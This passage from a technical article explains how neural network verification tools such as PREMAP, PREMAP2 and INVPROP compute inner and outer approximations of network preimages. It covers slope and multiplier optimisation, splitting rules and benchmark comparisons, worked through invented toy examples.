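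The smooth score can also rank two slopes in the wrong order. This illustration is invented and doesn't come from the PREMAP papers. It uses g(x) = ReLU(x) − 0.5 on [−2, 1], as above, where the exact preimage is [0.5, 1], or one sixth of the interval. With a single constraint, the score of a point is σ(αx − 0.5). Integrating it over the interval gives the average score that a very large sample would produce:

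| Slope α | Under-approximation | Share of interval | Average score | Average score with the bound multiplied by 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | empty | 0 | 0.378 | 0.007 |
| 0.5 | the point x = 1 | 0 | 0.328 | 0.046 |
| 1 | [0.5, 1] | 0.167 | 0.298 | 0.167 |

The average score falls continuously from α = 0, where the under-approximation is empty, to α = 1, where it is the exact preimage. Gradient ascent therefore ends at the slope α = 0, and so at the empty set, wherever it starts. Optimising the worst-case objective would also give this slope.

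At α = 0 the linear bound is −0.5 everywhere. No point is in the set, but each one scores 0.378 because it is fairly close to being included. Raising the slope to 1 brings in the points between 0.5 and 1 and increases their scores, but it also lowers the bound at every negative x, and negative values make up two thirds of the interval. The negative points were already outside the set, so lowering their bounds doesn't reduce the true volume, but it lowers their scores enough to reduce the average.

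At α = 0, the gradient also does not depend on where the preimage is. Every point has the same score and therefore the same weight. Since the derivative of αx − 0.5 with respect to α is x, the gradient has the same sign as the average of x over the interval. On [−1, 2], the interval used with this function in the earlier example, the average is positive and the slope rises as it should. On [−2, 1], the average is negative, so the gradient is negative too.

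Multiplying the bound by 10 before applying the sigmoid corrects the order, as the last column shows. The sigmoid then resembles the yes-or-no test more closely, and points where the bound is −0.5 count for almost nothing. In this example, any factor above about 3 is enough. The multiplication doesn't change the under-approximation, because 10L(x) ≥ 0 exactly when L(x) ≥ 0. The tool can therefore choose different slopes for two networks with identical decisions and preimages, just because one produces outputs ten times as large.

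Larger factors also have drawbacks. At α = 0 the gradient still has the sign of the average x, so a tool that starts there stays there. With a factor of 10, gradient ascent returns to 0 from any slope below about 0.07, even though α = 1 now has a far higher score. A common heuristic starts the slope at 1 if u is larger than |l| and at 0 otherwise, which gives 0 on [−2, 1]. Very large factors also bring back the original problem with counting. With a factor of 100, a point at −0.5 has a gradient of around 10⁻²⁰, which is effectively zero. However, scaling reduces the log-sum-exp error. If a tool multiplies the bounds by t, takes the smooth minimum and divides the result by t, the error is at most (log K)/t.

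The formulas in both PREMAP papers and in Björklund and colleagues' algorithm have no scaling factor. It is unclear how often this causes problems in real networks, since their outputs vary in size and a bound depends on hundreds of slopes at once. Splitting also reduces the problem. If the tool halves [−2, 1] at −0.5, the neuron is stable on the left part. On the right part, [−0.5, 1], the average of x is positive, and the average score is 0.441 at α = 1, against 0.378 at α = 0. One extra split therefore lets the tool recover the exact preimage. In a large network, a misleading score would probably also lead to extra splits and extra polytopes.

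### Multipliers for neurons that the tool has split

Gradient descent can also adjust the multipliers β that the tool attaches to neurons it has split. For a neuron with input z, the tool subtracts βz from the lower bound where z ≥ 0 and adds βz where z < 0. It reverses these signs for over-approximations.

It isn't obvious why a term that lowers the bound should ever help. The benefit comes from the timing. The tool adds the term while the bound is still a function of z, before it replaces z with a looser linear function of the inputs. Here is another invented example. Let x range over [−1, 2], let a neuron in the second layer receive

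z(x) = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x) − 0.5 = |x| − 0.5

and let g(x) = ReLU(z) + 0.1. This function is positive everywhere. Before any split, a slope of 0 for the second-layer neuron gives the bound g ≥ 0.1 and proves the property on the whole interval.

If we now split that neuron, the part with z ≥ 0 consists of two pieces, [−1, −0.5] and [0.5, 2]. On both, g equals z + 0.1, but the tool still needs a bound that is linear in x. With slopes α and α′ for the two first-layer neurons, this bound is (α − α′)x − 0.4, which cannot be non-negative on both pieces. The best choice of slopes proves the property on [0.5, 2] but not on [−1, −0.5]. With a multiplier β, the bound starts as (1 − β)z + 0.1. At β = 1 the z term disappears, leaving 0.1, so the tool again proves the property on both pieces.

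This example is also an exception to Zhang and colleagues' result that splitting never loses any of the under-approximation. Their proof for neuron splits compares the bounds as functions of z, and the exact line is at least as high as the relaxed one when both are functions of z. The comparison can fail once a linear function of x replaces z, because that function may be negative where z is not. A tool can avoid the loss by using a suitable multiplier or by keeping the old bound for the new part.

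β = 1 isn't always a good choice. For ReLU(x) − 0.5 on [−1, 2], it made the under-approximation empty. Zhang and colleagues therefore optimise the multipliers together with the slopes, using the same smooth score.

They measured the effect on an MNIST network with six layers of 100 neurons each. The input region contained every image that differs from a given one by at most a fixed amount at each pixel, where pixel values run from 0 to 1. The tool split on neurons and aimed for a coverage ratio of 0.75:

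| Largest change per pixel | Polytopes without β | Polytopes with β | Coverage without β | Coverage with β | Seconds without β | Seconds with β |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.06 | 2 | 2 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 3.2 | 3.2 |
| 0.07 | 247 | 40 | 0.752 | 0.756 | 130.7 | 29.0 |
| 0.08 | 522 | 290 | 0.751 | 0.751 | 305.9 | 218.5 |
| 0.09 | 733 | 563 | 0.165 | 0.751 | 507.1 | 365.6 |

At 0.06 the problem is easy and the multipliers make no difference. At 0.07 they reduce the number of polytopes by a factor of six and the time by more than a factor of four. At 0.09 the tool reaches its target only with the multipliers. The precision gain of "up to 58.6%" in the paper's introduction is the difference between the two coverage ratios at 0.09.

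The gains were smaller when an attacker could change a small patch of the image in any way. For a patch of 4 × 4 pixels in the centre, coverage rose from 0.382 to 0.427 with the same 678 polytopes. For an 8 × 7 patch in the corner, it rose from 0.033 to 0.214. Both results are far below the target of 0.75. These two runs took 13% and 38% longer, although Zhang and colleagues call the extra computation marginal.

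The multipliers did not help with over-approximations. In four patch experiments, the tool produced the same number of polytopes and the same coverage to three decimal places with and without them, but took 6% to 10% longer with them. The optimised values of β were almost always close to 0. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the objective is nearly flat there, which would make the multipliers hard to optimise, but they don't test this. The sigmoid may be the cause, because where the upper bounds are far above zero, every score is close to 1 and small changes to β barely affect it.

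### The comparison that is missing

The multiplier experiment compares volume-optimised multipliers with no multipliers, so it cannot show whether multipliers chosen for the worst-case bound would have worked just as well.

The same gap exists for the slopes. Neither PREMAP paper reports an experiment that changes only the objective for α while keeping the samples and splitting rule fixed. The first paper tests the choice of region, the choice of input to split, the sample size and the coverage target. The journal paper tests a smoothed rule for splitting inputs and the multipliers, and compares splitting on inputs with splitting on neurons. Both papers include pictures of the parking example in which the under-approximation grows after PREMAP optimises the slopes for volume. The baseline in these pictures uses unoptimised slopes, so they show that tuning the slopes helps, but not how much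 of the benefit ordinary α-CROWN would have provided.

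## How does the choice of where to split change?

Besides choosing slopes, both kinds of tool must decide in every round of the search which region to split and where to cut it. The right choices depend on whether the objective is worst-case or volume-based.

### The two searches step by step

Zhang, Bandara and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Neural Network Verification via Order Leading Exploration of Branch-and-Bound Trees*, lay out the classic worst-case search. The tool keeps a queue of regions, which at first contains only C, and repeats these steps:

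1. Take the region at the front of the queue and compute a lower bound on the output constraint.
2. If the bound is positive, drop the region, because the property holds throughout it.
3. If the bound is negative, run the network on the input that the bounding step returns as a suspected violation. If this input really violates the property, stop and answer "no".
4. If it doesn't, the alarm was false. Split the region and put both parts at the back of the queue.

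If the queue runs empty, the answer is "yes".

PREMAP's volume search starts with one polytope for all of C. It then repeatedly splits the region with the largest estimated gap between preimage and polytope, and computes a new polytope for each part. The search stops when the total estimated volume of the polytopes reaches a target, such as 90% of the estimated volume of the preimage, or when it reaches its limit on rounds.

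| | Worst-case search | Volume search for an under-approximation |
|---|---|---|
| Next region | The oldest, or the likeliest to contain a counterexample | The one with the largest estimated volume gap |
| Where to cut | Where the lower bound should rise most | Where the cut gains most volume, or divides the sampled volume most evenly |
| When a region is finished | When its lower bound is positive | When its gap is zero, although its polytope stays in the answer |
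| When the search ends | When every region is proved, or at the first counterexample | When coverage reaches the target |
| Result of stopping early | "Unknown" | A valid but smaller set |

A worst-case search can't ignore a region just because it is small. If a part with a billionth of the volume of C still has a negative bound, it might contain a counterexample, so the tool has to keep searching it. A volume search with a 90% target can leave that part unresolved.

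Björklund and colleagues plot the coverage of a volume search over time for a stop sign with a triangular patch of possible glare. The search proves nothing at first because the bounds are too loose. Coverage then rises quickly, before levelling off as the remaining regions get smaller.

### Which region comes next

The plain queue handles regions in order of arrival, even when some are much more likely than others to contain a counterexample. Two papers from 2025 replace it with a ranking. Fukuda, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Branch-and-Bound Tree Exploration for Neural Network Verification*, score each unsettled region by

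λ × (number of splits so far)/(number of neurons) + (1 − λ) × (lower bound)/(lowest bound found)

where λ is a weight between 0 and 1, which they set to 0.5. The first term is there because each split removes some relaxation error, so a bound that stays negative after many splits is less likely to be a false alarm. The second term is larger for regions whose bound is further below zero. Since the score can mislead, their tool also makes some visits to regions that it has neglected. Zhang, Bandara and colleagues use the same score in two ways. One version always follows the higher score, and the other makes random choices early on and fewer of them later.

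The gains can be large. On 173 problems for one image classifier, the version that always follows the score solved 154 within the time limit, while the same bounding method with a plain queue solved 42. On a small digit classifier, however, the ranking made almost no difference (95 solved against 96).

A ranking like this mostly helps when the property is false, because the search can stop at the first counterexample. If the property is true, the tool has to prove every region anyway, so the order shouldn't matter as long as it doesn't affect how each region is split. Fukuda and colleagues found this pattern on a small digit classifier, where their tool was faster on false properties and about as fast on true ones. On a deeper network it was also faster on true properties, which they attribute to an interaction with the rule for choosing neurons.

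In a volume search, the order matters whenever the tool stops before every gap is closed. Zhang and colleagues rank a region R by

priority(R) = vol(R)/N × (number of sampled points in the preimage − number in the polytope)

Both counts use the same N points, drawn uniformly from R. The tool runs the network on each point to check whether it is in the preimage. The result estimates how much volume further splitting of R could add. For an over-approximation, the two counts swap places.

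Here is an invented example with three regions of a box of volume 1:

| Region | Volume | Share where the property holds | Share the polytope covers | Volume gap | Lower bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 0.5 | 90% | 50% | 0.20 | −1 |
| Q | 0.1 | 90% | 60% | 0.03 | −6 |
| R | 0.4 | 0% | 0% | 0 | −3 |

If all three regions have had the same number of splits, the worst-case score ranks Q first, R second and P last. Every input in R is a counterexample, so a worst-case search would end as soon as the tool tested one. In a volume search, R has priority zero because it contains no preimage, and P comes first. The preimage has a total volume of 0.54 and the polytopes cover 0.31, so reaching the 90% target requires covering another 0.176. Region P alone could supply that, in which case the tool would never split Q, the region that a worst-case search should examine first.

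### Cutting an input interval

Finding the best split exactly takes too much computation, even for the worst-case objective. In *Partition-Based Convex Relaxations for Certifying the Robustness of ReLU Neural Networks*, Anderson, Ma and colleagues (2021) prove that it is NP-hard to find the two-part split that minimises the actual error of a linear-programming relaxation. They instead minimise an upper bound on that error, which they calculate with a formula. Practical tools also use rules of thumb.

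The simplest rule halves the longest side of the box. Zhang and colleagues report that it gains little volume per round. Strong branching instead tries every possible split and keeps the best one. Lu and Kumar (2019), in *Neural Network Branching for Neural Network Verification*, report that it needs among the fewest regions of any rule but is far too slow when there are thousands of neurons to try. They trained a second neural network to imitate its choices, which roughly halved both the number of regions and the running time compared with the best hand-written rule.

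PREMAP's rule for inputs is a form of strong branching that scores volume instead of the lower bound. For each input feature, the tool halves that feature's interval, computes a polytope for each half, and adds up

Σ_j σ(min over i of L_i(x_j))

over sampled points for both halves. It then cuts the feature with the highest total. Here σ is the sigmoid from the slope objective, but the tool can keep the exact minimum this time because it only compares the totals and doesn't need their gradient. For over-approximations, it uses the upper bounds U_i and picks the lowest total.

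The first version of PREMAP counted the points inside the polytopes instead, which gives no guidance while the under-approximation is empty. For example, the smallest bound at a typical point might be −3 after cutting the first feature and −0.1 after cutting the second. Neither cut yields any volume, so both counts are zero. The smoothed scores are about 0.05 and 0.48, so the tool cuts the second feature, after which one more split may produce a non-empty polytope.

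Zhang and colleagues compared the two scores on three controllers: Cartpole, Lunarlander (landing a spacecraft) and Dubinsrejoin (flying in formation behind another aircraft). For under-approximations, smoothing reduced the number of polytopes by 43.6% on average and the time by 51.0%. The largest reductions were on Lunarlander, at about 81% for both. For over-approximations, the average reductions were 50.8% in polytopes and 49.6% in time. Both scores are volume-based, so the comparison doesn't show how either would perform against a worst-case rule.

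Trying every feature is practical when there are four or eight. An MNIST image has 784, so the tool would have to bound 1,568 candidate regions in every round, which can require more memory than a graphics processor has.

### Splitting on a neuron

For images, PREMAP splits on unstable neurons instead. In the parking network, one such split divides the square along the line x₂ = −0.99x₁ + 0.97. For neurons in deeper layers, the boundary can bend, so PREMAP replaces it with a linear approximation to keep each part of the answer a polytope.

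Zhang and colleagues reject the usual worst-case rule, which picks the neuron whose split promises the largest rise in the output's lower bound. (One sentence in that passage gives the goal as minimising under-approximations and maximising over-approximations. This is a slip, since their definitions and formulas have it the other way round.) Their own rule runs the sampled points through the network once and picks the neuron that divides them most evenly. For a neuron with input z, Björklund and colleagues write the score as

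balance = 1 − |2 × (share of points with z ≥ 0) − 1|

An even split scores 1, a split of 25% to 75% scores 0.5, and a neuron with all the points on one side scores 0.

The reason for this rule is partly practical. According to Björklund and colleagues, the original tool draws one large sample at the start and divides it at every split. Uneven splits would soon leave some regions with too few points for reliable volume estimates. Their successor tool, PREMAP2, draws new points when a region has too few, so it depends less on balanced splits.

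The two ways of splitting suit different problems. Zhang and colleagues compared them on small regions of the three controllers, with a target coverage of 0.75:

| Controller | Polytopes, input splits | Polytopes, neuron splits | Seconds, input splits | Seconds, neuron splits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cartpole | 3 | 106 | 4.2 | 12.6 |
| Lunarlander | 36 | 134 | 35.1 | 14.2 |
| Dubinsrejoin | 2 | 226 | 3.6 | 34.9 |

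Input splitting always needed fewer polytopes than neuron splitting. Halving an input interval shrinks the range of many neurons and can make several of them stable, whereas a neuron split is certain to stabilise only one. But each input split takes longer to choose. On Lunarlander, input splitting took about a second per polytope and neuron splitting about a tenth of a second, so neuron splitting finished first despite producing almost four times as many polytopes.

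### Why an even split can be the wrong one

An even split says nothing about how much the bounds will improve. Here is another invented example. Let x range over [−2, 2] and let

g(x) = ReLU(x) − ReLU(x + 1) + 0.5

The property holds for x up to −0.5, so the preimage has length 1.5. Both neurons are unstable. Using the lower line for the first and the upper line for the second gives

g(x) ≥ (α − ¾)x − 1

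The best worst-case slope is α = ¾, which proves a minimum of −1. The best slope for volume is α = 0, which proves the property for x up to −4/3. The next table shows what happens after splitting each neuron, with new bounds on each part and the best slope for each objective:

| Split | Share of points on each side | Proved minimum | Proved length | Coverage ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | | −1 | 0.67 | 0.44 |
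| First neuron, at x = 0 | 50% and 50% | −0.5 | 1 | 0.67 |
| Second neuron, at x = −1 | 25% and 75% | −0.5 | 1.5 | 1 |

Splitting either neuron raises the proved minimum to its true value of −0.5, so a worst-case rule ranks them equally. The balance rule picks the first neuron, which recovers two thirds of the preimage, while splitting the second would recover all of it.

The relaxation error is a better guide to which neuron to split. With α = 0, the first neuron's lower line is flat and matches ReLU exactly for negative inputs. The second neuron's upper line is too high for those inputs, and this error keeps the polytope small. A rule based on the error for negative inputs would therefore select the second neuron.

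### PREMAP2's test of ten rules

Björklund and colleagues tested ten rules for scoring neurons, including several of this kind:

| Rules | What gives a neuron a high score |
|---|---|
| balance, soft | The split divides the sampled points evenly (soft replaces the count with a sigmoid) |
| lower, width | The lower limit l is far below zero, or the interval [l, u] is wide |
| loose, bound | The interval [l, u] is much wider than the range of values that the samples reach |
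| gap | The upper line is far above ReLU at zero |
| area, under, extra | The linear bound has a large error for negative neuron inputs, weighted by its effect on the output constraints |

The last three measure the same error as an area, as a single distance, and as an average over the sampled points. The "balance" rule comes from PREMAP, while "lower" and "gap" come from work on worst-case verification. Björklund and colleagues note that the verifier β-CROWN uses "lower".

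Experiments with PREMAP2 on controllers and image classifiers used many random combinations of the rules, each with about half of them switched off. Progress was measured as the change in coverage ratio divided by the time taken, relative to the best run on the same task. Runs tended to progress faster with more weight on the "area", "under" or "extra" rules, and more slowly with more weight on "balance" or "lower".

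They then fitted a statistical model to the runs and used it to predict the best mixture. That mixture gives weight 1 to extra, 0.75 to area, 0.5 to under and 0.25 to gap, with a predicted score of 0.837 on a scale where 1 is the fastest run for each task. The best mixture of two rules scored 0.804 and the best mixture of three scored 0.832. The uncertainties are about 0.01, so the exact weights probably matter little. The choice of these four rules seems more reliable, because the best mixtures for under-approximations and for over-approximations, fitted separately, also consist mainly of them.

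This weakens the claim that volume needs its own rule for choosing neurons. PREMAP's volume-specific rule did badly, as did one of the rules from worst-case verification. The best rules measure relaxation error, which hurts both objectives, and one of them (gap) comes from the worst-case literature.

The study doesn't refute Zhang and colleagues' original argument, though. They objected to rules that estimate how much a split will raise the final worst-case bound, and none of the ten rules tested does this. "Lower", for example, looks only at how negative the neuron's own input can be. Nobody ran the same ten rules in a worst-case verifier to see whether the ranking would change.

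Volume also affects the error-based rules, even though their definitions don't involve it, because PREMAP2 computes area, under and extra from the linear bounds it has just optimised for volume. In the invented example, the volume slope α = 0 gives the first neuron a score of zero on all three rules, so they correctly choose the second. With the worst-case slope α = ¾, the first neuron's lower line is too low for negative inputs, and all three rules would choose the first neuron.

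### Controllers

Björklund and colleagues compared PREMAP2 with the original PREMAP on five control tasks, with ten runs per task, a limit of ten minutes and neuron splitting in both tools. On the two easiest tasks, parking and aircraft collision avoidance, both tools reached the target within four seconds, and PREMAP2 was between four and five times as fast. The other three are more revealing. The last column of this table adds Zhang and colleagues' own results for PREMAP with input splitting, on the same input regions and with the same target of 0.75:

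| Controller | PREMAP, neuron splits | PREMAP2, neuron splits | PREMAP, input splits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lunarlander | 0.488 after 600 s | 0.750 after 30 s | 0.751 after 76 s |
| Cartpole | 0.266 after 600 s | 0.776 after 21 s | 0.755 after 31 s |
| Dubinsrejoin | 0.000 after 600 s | 0.465 after 596 s | 0.751 after 183 s |

With neuron splits alone, PREMAP2 performs much better than PREMAP. On Cartpole, PREMAP2 needed about 16 regions, while PREMAP used more than 4,600 and covered barely a quarter of the preimage.

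But PREMAP was not using input splitting, its better method for these tasks. Björklund and colleagues acknowledge that input splitting might suit some of them better, and the results in the last column support this. With input splits, PREMAP reached the target on all three controllers, including Dubinsrejoin, where PREMAP2 fell well short. The times in the last column come from different hardware, so small differences in speed mean little, but input splitting gave clearly better coverage on Dubinsrejoin. For a controller with eight inputs and 512 hidden neurons, the kind of split can matter more than the rule for choosing neurons.

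Over-approximations were easier for both tools. On Dubinsrejoin, PREMAP took 221 seconds to get within 25% of the preimage's volume, and PREMAP2 took about 2 seconds.

### Patches on traffic signs

The image experiments are a fairer test of neuron splitting, because there are too many inputs to split one by one. Björklund and colleagues let an attacker make any change to a randomly placed patch of a 32 × 32 pixel traffic-sign image, with patches ranging from 3 × 3 to 6 × 6 pixels. Each pixel has three colour values, so even the smallest patch has 27 inputs, and halving each of them once would produce about 134 million regions.

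They ran PREMAP, PREMAP2 and ProbSpec, a tool by Boetius and colleagues that bounds probabilities and splits only on inputs. They added support for convolutional networks to the original PREMAP, which lacked it. For the hard cases, where at least one tool had to split, the next table shows the average coverage ratio and the share of cases in which each tool reached its target within ten minutes. The targets were 0.9 for under-approximations and 1.1 for over-approximations.

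| Approximation and network | PREMAP | PREMAP2 | ProbSpec |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under, fully connected | 32%, ratio 0.37 | 79%, ratio 0.84 | 4%, ratio 0.05 |
| Under, convolutional | 30%, ratio 0.31 | 68%, ratio 0.69 | 5%, ratio 0.05 |
| Over, fully connected | 4%, ratio 2.05 | 61%, ratio 1.30 | 0%, ratio 8.18 |
| Over, convolutional | 0%, ratio 8.65 | 50%, ratio 1.94 | 0%, ratio 17.61 |

PREMAP2 completed more than twice the share of under-approximations that PREMAP did. ProbSpec almost never finished a hard case, as one would expect from input splitting with this many inputs. Results also varied widely between runs. For PREMAP2's under-approximations on the convolutional network, the standard deviation of the coverage ratio is 0.42, so many runs finished while others covered very little.

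The convolutional network was harder even though it has fewer weights, because difficulty depends on how many neurons may need splitting. Its first layer alone has 28,800 neurons, compared with 900 in the whole fully connected network.

### How much of the gain comes from the splitting rule

PREMAP2 differs from PREMAP in several ways, so these comparisons don't isolate the effect of the new neuron scores. Björklund and colleagues switched three of the changes on and off separately on three image datasets, excluding cases that needed no splitting. The new scores gave the largest improvement, and a set of shortcuts also helped a lot. Recomputing the intervals [l, u] throughout the network after each split had only a minor effect, because the extra computation offset much of the time saved, especially in convolutional networks.

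PREMAP2 can use samples to decide which regions to discard or stop refining, a freedom that worst-case search doesn't have. When building an under-approximation, it can discard a region without computing any bounds if no sampled point there is in the preimage. If the samples missed a small piece of the preimage, the under-approximation loses a little volume but is still correct. When building an over-approximation, it can stop refining a region if every sampled point there is in the preimage, since there is almost nothing left to trim.

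Another shortcut applies when all the sampled points fall on one side of a neuron, which means the other side is either unreachable or has almost no volume. The tool can find every such neuron by running the samples through the network once, then split them all together, which removes their relaxation error before the slow bounding step. An under-approximation can safely leave out the sides with no samples, but an over-approximation has to keep any it hasn't ruled out. A robustness verifier can't skip them without a proof, because a single counterexample there would change its answer.

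## Can worst-case bounds alone build a tight approximation of the preimage?

PREMAP replaces the worst-case objective with a volume objective. The INVPROP tool keeps the worst-case objective but applies it to the position of the inputs instead of the value of the output. *Provably Bounding Neural Network Preimages* (Kotha, Brix and colleagues, 2023) uses INVPROP to build over-approximations without optimising a volume.

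### Bounding the inputs instead of the output

A direction c is a vector with one entry per input. If we can prove that c·x ≥ m for every x in the preimage, then the half-space c·x ≥ m contains the whole preimage. Intersecting such half-spaces for several directions gives an over-approximation. In two dimensions, for example, the directions (1, 0), (−1, 0), (0, 1) and (0, −1) give a box.

Each direction is a separate worst-case problem:

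minimise c·x over all x in C with g₁(x) ≥ 0, ..., g_K(x) ≥ 0

Ordinary bound propagation has no way to use constraints on the output. INVPROP brings them in through multipliers γ₁, ..., γ_K, none of them negative. If x is in the preimage, every γ_i g_i(x) is at least 0, so subtracting these terms can only lower the value:

c·x ≥ c·x − γ₁g₁(x) − ... − γ_K g_K(x)

The tool can now bound the right-hand side over the whole box using standard linear relaxations of the network. Any non-negative multipliers and any slopes α between 0 and 1 give a valid half-space, so gradient ascent can search over them for the highest bound. Setting every multiplier to 0 recovers ordinary bound propagation.

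Kotha and colleagues derive this by taking an exact formulation with integer variables for the ReLUs, relaxing it to a linear program, and taking the dual. They don't solve the linear program directly because doing so for every neuron would take too long.

Bounding the input changes which slope is best. Take g(x) = 0.5 − ReLU(x) on [−1, 2] again, where the best slope for the output bound, α = 0, removed nothing from the interval. To find the right-hand end of the preimage, [−1, 0.5], INVPROP would use c = −1:

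−x ≥ −x − γ(0.5 − αx) = (γα − 1)x − 0.5γ

For any slope α above 0.25, the best multiplier is γ = 1/α, which cancels x and proves that x ≤ 0.5/α. This bound is tightest at α = 1, where it is exact. So optimising a worst-case bound on the input gives the slope that is best for volume, because that input bound depends on where the linear bound crosses zero.

The multiplier explains only part of INVPROP's advantage. With one output constraint and fixed slopes, the best multiplier gives the minimum of c·x over the polytope where U(x) ≥ 0, by linear programming duality, and PREMAP would return the same polytope. INVPROP can do better by choosing different slopes for each direction and by using the output constraints inside the network.

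### Tightening every layer, repeatedly

A neuron's interval [l, u] normally has to hold for every input in C. For an over-approximation, it only has to hold for inputs in the preimage, because a bound that is wrong for other inputs can't remove any point of the preimage. INVPROP therefore uses the same multipliers to bound each neuron's input, which takes the place of c·x.

In ordinary bound propagation, a layer's intervals depend only on earlier layers, so one sweep through the network is enough. With output constraints, they also depend on later layers, so tightening one layer's intervals can make it possible to tighten another's. INVPROP starts with quickly computed intervals, then works back from the last hidden layer to the input, tightening both ends of every interval. It then updates the half-spaces and repeats the cycle as long as the half-spaces keep improving. The intervals don't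 depend on c, so all directions can share them.

Kotha and colleagues illustrate the benefit with a toy network, y = ReLU(x) + ReLU(x + 1), where x lies between −2 and 2 and the output must lie between 1 and 1.02. The input range alone limits x to [−2, 2], and the output constraint alone limits it to at most 1.02. Together they limit x to [0, 0.01], an interval more than 100 times narrower.

The repeated tightening is short enough to do by hand. The upper lines for the two neurons are x/2 + 1 and 3x/4 + 1.5, so y ≤ 1.25x + 2.5. Applying a multiplier to the constraint y − 1 ≥ 0 gives

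x ≥ (1 − 1.25γ)x − 1.5γ

The minimum of the right-hand side over [−2, 2] is −2 at γ = 0. It rises to −1.2 at γ = 0.8 and falls after that, so the first pass proves x ≥ −1.2. The constraint y ≤ 1.02, with both slopes at 1, gives x ≤ 0.01. The new interval allows tighter upper lines, which shorten the interval again:

| Pass | Proved interval for x | Width |
|---|---|---|
| Start | [−2, 2] | 4 |
| 1 | [−1.2, 0.01] | 1.21 |
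| 2 | [−0.0137, 0.01] | 0.0237 |
| 3 | [−0.0041, 0.01] | 0.0141 |
| 4 | [−0.0017, 0.01] | 0.0117 |
| Limit | [0, 0.01] | 0.01 |

### How widths multiply into volume

If every width of a d-dimensional box shrinks by a factor r, its volume shrinks by r^d. Halving the widths divides the volume by 4 in two dimensions and by 1,024 in ten. Even a 10% reduction in each width divides the volume by about 38,000 in 100 dimensions. A tool can therefore reduce the volume a lot by making small improvements to the worst-case bounds.

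Kotha and colleagues measured the effect of repeated tightening on the double integrator, a standard control problem whose state consists of a position and a velocity. The task is to enclose the states from which the controller would steer into an obstacle ten steps later. They chained ten copies of the controller and the system's dynamics into one 21-layer network. Repeated tightening reduced the total width of the intervals in the second hidden layer by two orders of magnitude, and the volume of the over-approximation by four. This is consistent with volume scaling as the square of width in two dimensions (100² = 10,000), although the measured widths belong to hidden neurons, not to the input set.

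With 40 directions spaced 9 degrees apart and no splitting, INVPROP reached a coverage ratio of 1.46 in 17.9 seconds. ReBreach-LP, the leading available tool in 2023, reached 4,021 in 42.9 seconds, even though it split the input region. The paper's claim to be more than 2,500 times tighter comes from this comparison. The volumes are estimates from a million samples, and the comparison omits a newer method that improved on ReBreach-LP, because the newer method's code was numerically unstable over ten steps.

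The second control task was a quadrotor with six state variables, where the tools had to find a box for the three position coordinates. ReBreach-LP divided the problem into 15,625 parts and found a box of volume 0.064 in 662 seconds. INVPROP found a box of volume 0.0000249 in 214 seconds, without splitting. The paper describes this as 257 times tighter, but the two volumes differ by a factor of about 2,570, so one of the printed figures is wrong. Even the larger factor requires only a 14-fold reduction in each of the box's three widths.

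### Limits of half-spaces

An intersection of half-spaces is convex, so one that contains the preimage can't be smaller than the preimage's convex hull, the smallest convex set containing the preimage. On [−1, 2], the preimage of the earlier constraint |x| − 0.5 ≥ 0 has two pieces with a total length of 2. Its convex hull is the whole interval, which has length 3, so the coverage ratio can't fall below 1.5 however tight the bounds are. Splitting at x = 0 and bounding each side separately removes this limit.

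Kotha and colleagues ran into this limit with a network trained to recognise inputs unlike its training data. The normal inputs form two separate clusters, so their preimage isn't convex. A mixed-integer program, which handles the ReLUs exactly, reached a ratio of 1.47 with 40 directions after 1,562 seconds. INVPROP reached 4.39 in 3.8 seconds, so most of its excess volume came from relaxation. With the input region split into four quadrants, INVPROP reached 1.14 in 12 seconds, a tighter result than the exact method's single convex set.

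The directions also have to be chosen in advance. If the preimage is a disc, 40 evenly spaced directions with exact bounds give an area only 0.2% too large. But in ten dimensions, the tightest box around a ball has about 400 times the ball's volume, even though all 20 of its bounds are exact. Kotha and colleagues expect their method to work best with boxes in high dimensions and to struggle with shapes such as spheres. They leave the choice of directions to the application. PREMAP takes its directions from the linear bounds on the output constraints, so the directions change as it optimises the slopes for volume.

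Network depth is another limit. Tightening a layer requires a backward pass to the input, so doubling the number of layers doubles the number of passes and makes each about twice as long on average. Computation therefore grows quadratically with depth, whereas Zhang and colleagues report linear growth for PREMAP's use of output constraints. INVPROP can reduce the computation by tightening only the layers near the output, but this loses some precision.

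Finally, INVPROP can build an under-approximation only through the complement. An under-approximation has to exclude every violating input, and intervals that are valid only on the preimage can fail at those inputs. INVPROP can instead over-approximate the set where g_i(x) < 0 for each of the K constraints, then remove these sets from C. Every remaining input satisfies the property, but the result isn't a list of disjoint polytopes like PREMAP's output. The removed sets can also overlap, which makes the volume harder to calculate.

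### Comparisons with PREMAP

Zhang and colleagues found that INVPROP was better than PREMAP at over-approximation on the parking network, with an average coverage ratio over the four lots of 1.059 in 0.84 seconds, against 1.081 in 1.15 seconds. It was tighter and faster on every lot. They attribute this to INVPROP's output constraints, which improve the intervals inside the network and reduce the need for splitting. The problem also suits INVPROP because it has only two inputs and each preimage is close to a square, so a convex set fits well. PREMAP was better at under-approximation, covering 94.5% in 1.12 seconds, against 90.9% in 2.40 seconds for INVPROP.

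For three larger controllers, Zhang and colleagues used an updated INVPROP that supports both kinds of approximation. PREMAP's targets were 0.75 for under-approximations and 1.25 for over-approximations:

| Controller and approximation | INVPROP coverage | INVPROP seconds | INVPROP polytopes | PREMAP coverage | PREMAP seconds | PREMAP polytopes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cartpole, under | 0.760 | 19.8 | 81 | 0.766 | 13.3 | 25 |
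| Lunarlander, under | 0.756 | 325.2 | 256 | 0.759 | 8.1 | 12 |
| Dubinsrejoin, under | 0.441 | 360.7 | 295 | 0.765 | 12.7 | 20 |
| Cartpole, over | 1.119 | 224.7 | 196 | 1.242 | 5.8 | 8 |
| Lunarlander, over | 1.378 | 358.4 | 221 | 1.247 | 50.2 | 90 |
| Dubinsrejoin, over | 1.876 | 361.2 | 205 | 1.232 | 8.8 | 13 |

PREMAP was faster in every row and always reached its target. INVPROP missed the target in three rows, each time stopping at about 360 seconds, which suggests a time limit. Zhang and colleagues conclude that PREMAP was more precise on all three controllers, but INVPROP's over-approximation for Cartpole was clearly tighter. The times in that row are hard to compare because PREMAP stopped once it passed 1.25, while INVPROP continued to 1.119.

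The results don't show which objective is better, because the tools also differ in how they split. Zhang and colleagues credit PREMAP's advantage to its choice of regions and splits, which is plausible given how many more polytopes INVPROP needed. A test of the objective would have to give both tools the same regions and the same intervals inside the network, and Zhang and colleagues report no such run.

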